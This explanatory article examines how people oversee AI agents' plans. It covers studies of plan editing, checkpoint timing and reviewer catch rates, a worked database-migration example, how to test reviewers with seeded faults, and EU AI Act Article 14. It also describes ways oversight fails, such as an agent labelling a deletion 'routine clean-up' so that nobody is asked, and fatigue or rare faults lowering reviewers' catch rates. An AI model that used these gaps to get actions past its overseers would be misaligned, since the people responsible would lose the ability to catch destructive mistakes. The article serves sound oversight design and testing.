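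Involvement did not help people judge when to trust the agent. In every group, trust in a plan matched its quality about half the time, no better than chance. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed one. One participant who reviewed the plans wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

Editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. In the alarm task, when the agent carried out the plan unaided, correct results fell from 95 per cent with the original plans to 75 per cent with edited ones. Editing helped with one flawed plan, which combined two currency trades in a step that could carry out only one. Without edits the task always failed, but 10 to 13 per cent of people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

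Correcting the agent's actions during the run clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and the share of correct trips rose from about 5 per cent to just over 20 per cent when people could intervene. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the run helps more consistently than involvement in planning. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups did not differ significantly in how often they got correct results. People who were more involved also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

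The agent used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and its plans needed only a few actions. Current models write far better plans, so an owner is now more likely to start with a sound plan that a careless edit could spoil. When an owner finds a problem, describing it and letting the agent revise the plan might work better than rewriting the steps by hand.

Checking partway through can also save time compared with approving only the result. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating when a check is worthwhile, which weighs the time it takes against the expected work of fixing errors later. If an agent has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting each step right, the chance that it gets eight steps right is only 34 per cent (0.875^8). Someone who waits until the end will usually have to search for an error and have the agent redo the steps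 after it.

In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5 per cent. They cut it by about 29 per cent when the agent made an early mistake, but added 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. Each check took 38 per cent less time than a check at the end, because people considered only the most recent steps. With a more reliable agent, fewer checks would be worthwhile. An agent that got each step right 99 per cent of the time, for example, would get all eight steps right 92 per cent of the time.

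The calculation includes only time and applies only if the agent can redo its work. Extra time cannot restore a deleted database, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that future designs consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent seems.

### Using short waits for review

Agents also make decisions that were not in the plan, and people often have a minute or two to spare while the agent works. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a side panel that lists choices the agent made without the user's instructions and ideas for what to do next. Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make videos or small web tools, with and without the panel. The median wait was about 75 seconds.

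Participants spent 13 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs with the panel and 35 per cent without it. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions they did not want. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and some participants found the suggestions too frequent. One said that "thinking one step ahead is comfortable", but suggestions that arrived during that thinking led to a tiring loop. The tasks had low stakes and the panel was new to everyone, so people may use it less in ordinary work. The study did not measure how many unwanted decisions participants missed.

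While the agent works, the person waiting can review choices that are still reversible, such as the layout of a page. Before a deletion, the agent should stop and wait for approval, since it might otherwise delete something before the person finishes reading.

### Spending limited attention

The evidence favours giving people few requests, and putting more information and time into each. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to select them. Fixed rules block some actions outright and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. For a plan, a reviewer could apply the same idea in five steps:

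1. For each decision, write down the last moment when someone could undo it and the damage if it is wrong. Include things that happen by themselves, such as a backup expiring. A decision may be reversible today but not next week.
2. Give routine checks to software. They need definite answers that leave evidence, such as "both databases contain the same number of customers". *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) makes a similar point about the model that decides whether the agent has reached its goal. It can verify "all tests pass" from the test output, but a bare assertion could satisfy "finish the project".
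3. Group the remaining decisions that affect the same thing into one question, and state what they do together. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions as a batch.
4. Ask while every option is still open. If the agent will learn something important later, have it ask again just before the irreversible step.
5. When the plan changes, ask again about the changed decisions and everything that depends on them. Show the old and new versions side by side, and leave the other approvals in place.

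The sorting in the first step can follow this table:

| | Little damage if wrong | Serious damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let the agent proceed | Check automatically, and ask if the check fails |
| Hard to undo | Set a rule, or include it in a grouped question | Ask a person before the agent acts |

Someone who understands the work should decide which actions need approval, or at least check those decisions. If an agent labels a deletion "routine clean-up", the deletion will be misclassified and nobody will be told about it. If it is unclear whether an action is reversible, it is safer to treat it as irreversible.

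Organisations can also limit fatigue among people who approve requests all day. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and questions such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. They did not test how many errors these measures would catch.

### The approvals in the database plan

Sorting the shop's plan leaves five of its 40 decisions for the owner to approve. Four are the decisions that cause the loss, and the fifth is the email to customers, which needs approval because nobody can unsend it.

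| Decision | Last chance to change it | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 7: copy only active customers | Day 7, while the old database still exists | The owner, before the run |
| 18: let the backups expire | Just before they expire on day 5 | The owner, before the run |
| 33: delete the old database | Just before the deletion on day 7 | The owner, before the run and again on day 7 |
| 38: check unpaid invoices | Just before the check on day 10 | The owner, before the run |
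| The email to customers | Just before the agent sends it | The owner, before the run |
| The other 35 | Varies, but mistakes do little lasting damage | Software, with a question to the owner if a check fails |

Before the run, the owner gets two questions. One shows the email's text and recipients. The other combines decisions 7, 18, 33 and 38: "From day 7, the shop will have no records of customers who have been inactive for 24 months. The agent will check unpaid invoices on day 10. Will anyone need those records?" The owner may have to ask whoever sends the invoices, which is easy because nothing has happened yet.

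Suppose the answer is that some of those customers still owe money. The agent changes decision 7 to copy everyone and moves the invoice check in decision 38 to day 6. It then shows the owner both changes, with the old wording beside the new. It should also show the deletion again, even though its wording hasn't changed, because copying more records takes longer and might not finish by day 7. The owner doesn't need to approve the email again.

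The agent should change decision 18 to keep the backups until the owner approves deleting them. The original plan deletes them on day 5 unless someone intervenes, so an owner who is ill that week would lose them without having decided anything. Under the new default, if the owner doesn't answer, the shop pays for some extra storage but loses no data.

On day 7, software compares the number of customers and the total of unpaid invoices in the two databases. If the figures differ, the agent reports the difference and leaves the old database alone. If they match, the agent asks the owner for permission to delete the old database, giving its exact name, both sets of figures and the result of the invoice check. The approval should cover only that database and that request. If the name changes or new records appear in the old database before the deletion, the agent has to compare the figures and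 ask again.

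## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Suppose the owner approves the deletion within a minute of the request on day 7. They may have compared the two sets of figures, or approved the request without checking them. The approval log looks the same either way. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to give them plans with known faults and count how many of the faults they find.

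### Why approval logs are not enough

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how well they catch errors. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 plans in a year, and 20 of them are seriously flawed. One reviewer rejects 14 of the flawed plans and 98 sound ones. Another rejects 112 plans at random and catches about two of the flawed ones. Both approve 89 per cent of the plans, though the first is far better at finding flaws. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may be improving or the reviewer may be getting tired.

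Time stamps can show that a reviewer finished too quickly to have read the plan, since nobody can read 40 decisions in ten seconds. But a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a plan may be tracing it carefully, rereading a paragraph they don't understand, or taking a break.

Asking reviewers how sure they are isn't a reliable way to tell whether they caught the errors either. In the Microsoft studies, one interface made people about as confident in their mistaken approvals as in their correct ones.

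### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The catch rate is the share of faulty plans that reviewers identify as faulty. The first reviewer above caught 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Someone who rejects every plan would have a catch rate of 100 per cent, so interpreting this figure also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound plans that reviewers wrongly reject. The same reviewer wrongly rejected 98 of 980 sound plans, or 10 per cent.

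Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate two things about a reviewer. Sensitivity is how well they can tell faulty plans from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem they need before they reject a plan. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

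d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer rejects faulty and sound plans equally often. The table adds a third, more suspicious reviewer to the two above.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
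|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most faults but is worse than the careful one at telling good plans from bad. A shop might still prefer the suspicious reviewer for deletions, where a missed fault can destroy records and a needless rejection takes a few minutes. Both rates are therefore worth reporting alongside d′. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also recommends separating sensitivity from the criterion, because an AI system's recommendation can change how much evidence a person considers sufficient.

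*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high catch rate can be misleading, because a reviewer can achieve one while also rejecting most correct work. The reviewers in the experiment were five language models, not people. Each model judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. It saw every recommendation first without any explanation and, in separate trials, with each of three increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI system had supposedly checked its choice. On average, the models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors, however much detail they saw. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent.

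### Thirty-six programmers and an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people thought they had checked an agent's work with the defects they actually fixed. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming each completed six short tasks. In each, a coding agent wrote a function, which the participant could read, edit, run on their own examples or ask the agent about. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it, and the researchers warned them that this check covered only basic functionality.

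Each participant received two correct functions, two with an obvious defect that made the check fail, and two with a silent defect that the check did not reveal. In one task, the agent had to work out what each member of a club owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

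One result was missing, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants resolved 28 of them, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved it.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The average was 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for the others. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was almost a point higher for the one they resolved. But finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. People also use such scales differently, so a 4 from one reviewer can't be compared directly with a 4 from another.

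Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference could be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. The tasks that took longest also did not have the best results. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, and only one of 12 resolved the defect. They averaged 6.1 minutes on the refund task, and nine of 12 resolved the defect. Requiring reviewers to spend at least eight minutes would not have separated the good reviews from the bad ones.

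Resolution rose with programming skill, from 17 per cent among beginners to 39 per cent among intermediate programmers and 57 per cent among advanced ones. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the earlier advice to choose reviewers who know the work, and they do not support choosing reviewers for their familiarity with agents.

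The researchers also traced how far each participant got before handing over defective code:

| What happened | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

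In 29 of the 43 cases, participants never tested a specific way the code might be wrong, though many were active in other ways. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which produces a reassuring answer but no independent evidence. One participant recalled that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The first group had 12 people and the second had six, and the statistical test only narrowly passed the usual threshold. Across all the tasks, people resolved about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after. These results don't establish that the extra care fades quickly, but the possibility is worth testing.

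Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the study and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-half results. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Since everyone received their results, the improvement could be due to either practice or feedback.

The 39 per cent figure comes from six defects planted in small tasks and is not a general catch rate for people who review agents. Reviewing a plan is also different because the reviewer can't run it. The nearest equivalent to entering a refund is to follow one awkward case through the steps. For the database plan, this could be a customer who last bought something three years ago and still owes £200. The programmers also had a written list of requirements, whereas nothing in the database plan states that old debts matter.

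### The missing evidence on plan length

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of an agent's plan and measured how many faults reviewers caught. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in plans, but every plan in their four main tasks had six steps, and the four-step warm-up plan had no error. Code reviewers did better with a small change than with larger ones, as described earlier, but small changes may also be simpler.

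A rule such as "no more than 15 decisions per approval" is therefore a guess. An organisation that wants a limit will have to measure it with its own plans and reviewers, and it should test length and complexity separately. To test length, it could compare a short version of the database plan, containing decisions 7, 18, 33 and 38 and six unrelated ones, with a long version that adds 30 more unrelated ones. Both contain the same fault, so a lower catch rate for the long version would be an effect of length. To test complexity, it could use a second set of plans that all have 40 decisions but contain faults that require the reviewer to combine one, two, three or four of them.

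The organisation would need about 80 faulty plans of each length for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent.

### A test for plan review

Airports already test security staff in a similar way. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many of them project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, record how the staff respond and tell them how they did. A company could adapt the method to plans as follows:

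1. Collect real plans and have people who know the work examine them closely. Plans that pass become the sound ones.
2. Make a faulty copy of some plans. Half of the faults should be visible in a single step, such as a wrong database name. The other half should appear only when the reviewer combines several reasonable steps. Ghosh and colleagues' list of faults, which includes wrong, missing, unnecessary and misordered steps, is a useful starting point.
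3. Vary the length and the format, for example by showing some reviewers a summary by phase and others one that starts with assumptions. Rotate the versions so that each fault appears in every format, and never show one person both the sound and the faulty copy of a plan.
4. Shuffle the order. If the hardest plans always come last, their difficulty will look like fatigue.
5. Ask reviewers to approve, reject or question each plan and give a reason. Decide beforehand how to score questions. One that goes straight to the seeded fault should count as a catch.
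6. Tell reviewers the result once they have decided, and show them any fault they missed.

The faulty plans used in a test should not be able to run. The approval button for a test plan should send the reviewer's answer to the testers and never to the agent. As a second safeguard, the plan can refer to a dummy database and contain no working passwords. If reviewers see test plans during ordinary work, the testers should tell them immediately afterwards that the plan was a test, before they tell colleagues that a move is going ahead.

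A reviewer who rejects the database plan because they dislike the customer email has stopped the deletion by luck. To identify lucky rejections like this, Chen and colleagues recorded whether reviewers named the broken requirement when they rejected a recommendation. In a plan test, it makes sense to report how many faulty plans reviewers rejected and how many they rejected for the right reason. The testers should also investigate every false alarm, because the reviewer may have found a real fault that the experts missed.

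The proportion of faulty plans also affects the results, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are even rarer in real baggage checks and cancer screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

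A session in which a third of the plans are faulty will probably overstate how many faults reviewers catch in an ordinary week, because frequent faults make them more alert. It is still a good way to compare plan formats or lengths, since the extra alertness helps every version equally. To estimate the everyday catch rate, the company can slip an occasional test plan into normal work over several months.

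Testing should not replace a second reviewer. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. If managers use test results to punish misses but ignore false alarms, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting almost everything.

### Working out a result

Suppose a company tests its reviewers with 60 plans, of which 20 contain a seeded fault and 40 are sound. The reviewers catch 14 of the faults and wrongly reject four sound plans. The catch rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the same as for the careful reviewer earlier.

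With only 20 faults, the true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

(p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1−p)/n + k²/4n²)) / (1 + k²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of faulty plans and k is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, it runs from 48 to 85 per cent. The reviewers might miss half of all such faults or only one in seven. If they had caught 56 of 80 faults, also 70 per cent, the interval would run from 59 to 79 per cent. For the false-alarm rate of 4 in 40, it runs from 4 to 23 per cent.

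z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.81. A common approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.0 to 2.6. The reviewers can clearly tell faulty plans from sound ones, but the test does not show precisely how well. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, also used Wilson intervals for the two rates. It recalculated d′ from 1,000 random resamples of the data.

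The formula cannot be used if reviewers catch every fault or raise no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Here the hit rate becomes 14.5/21 and the false-alarm rate 4.5/41, and d′ falls slightly to about 1.7.

These intervals assume that the results are independent. If ten people each review the same two faulty plans, the company has 20 results but has learned about only two faults. It is better to use many different faults and spread them among the reviewers.

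Suppose that the reviewers caught nine of the ten faults that were in single steps, but only five of the other ten, which required combining steps to detect. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if both kinds were equally easy to catch. The company should test more faults of both kinds before redesigning its review around this apparent weakness.

### Finding out why reviewers missed a fault

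Patterns in the errors reviewers miss suggest what to change, provided the test includes enough plans to distinguish those patterns from chance. The table lists the main ones.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch faults in single steps but miss more as the number of steps to combine grows | Overload | Group dependent decisions, add a table of states, or ask the agent for a plan with fewer dependencies |
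| The catch rate falls during a session, even for short plans and simple faults | Fatigue | Send fewer requests, shorten sessions and rotate reviewers |
| Misses concentrate in one subject, such as billing, whatever the length of the plan | Missing knowledge | Add a reviewer who knows that subject |
| Reviewers find a fault in the full plan but miss it when they start from the summary | Misleading summary | State the assumptions, the irreversible actions and who gave each permission |
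| Reviewers catch most faults but also reject many sound plans | Too strict a criterion | Agree on grounds for rejection, and show which decision each piece of evidence concerns |

The last row's advice about evidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their models rejected far fewer correct recommendations when each restaurant review was labelled with the restaurant it described. People may respond differently, but the labels are easy to add.

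Overload and missing knowledge can be hard to tell apart, because a reviewer who misses the fault in the database plan may have lost track of the backups or may not know that old customers can owe money. After the test, the person running it can help separate the two by pointing to decisions 7, 18, 33 and 38 and asking the reviewer what they do together, without saying what is wrong. If the reviewer now sees the loss, they had the knowledge but had not connected the steps, and a better layout would probably help. If they still think the plan is fine, they probably need help from a colleague in billing.

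After changing the review, the company should test it again with new faults, since reviewers will remember the old ones. It should also measure the false-alarm rate again, because a new summary format that raises the catch rate from 70 to 90 per cent may have made faults easier to see, or it may only have made reviewers more suspicious.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will have a legal reason to know whether their reviewers catch errors. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The Act probably would not cover a shop moving its own customer database.

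According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
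- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

When certain systems identify someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum work is exempt.

These requirements do not apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as those covered by Annex I.

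Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum length for a plan. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an organisation might show that it complies. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has had training about automation bias. It takes little effort, but a reviewer could satisfy every item and still miss most errors. An experiment can measure whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold for a different task. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt about compliance.

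In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, their report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues similarly list detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the possible measures of effective oversight. The official technical standards may eventually be more specific, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of those meant to support the rules for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
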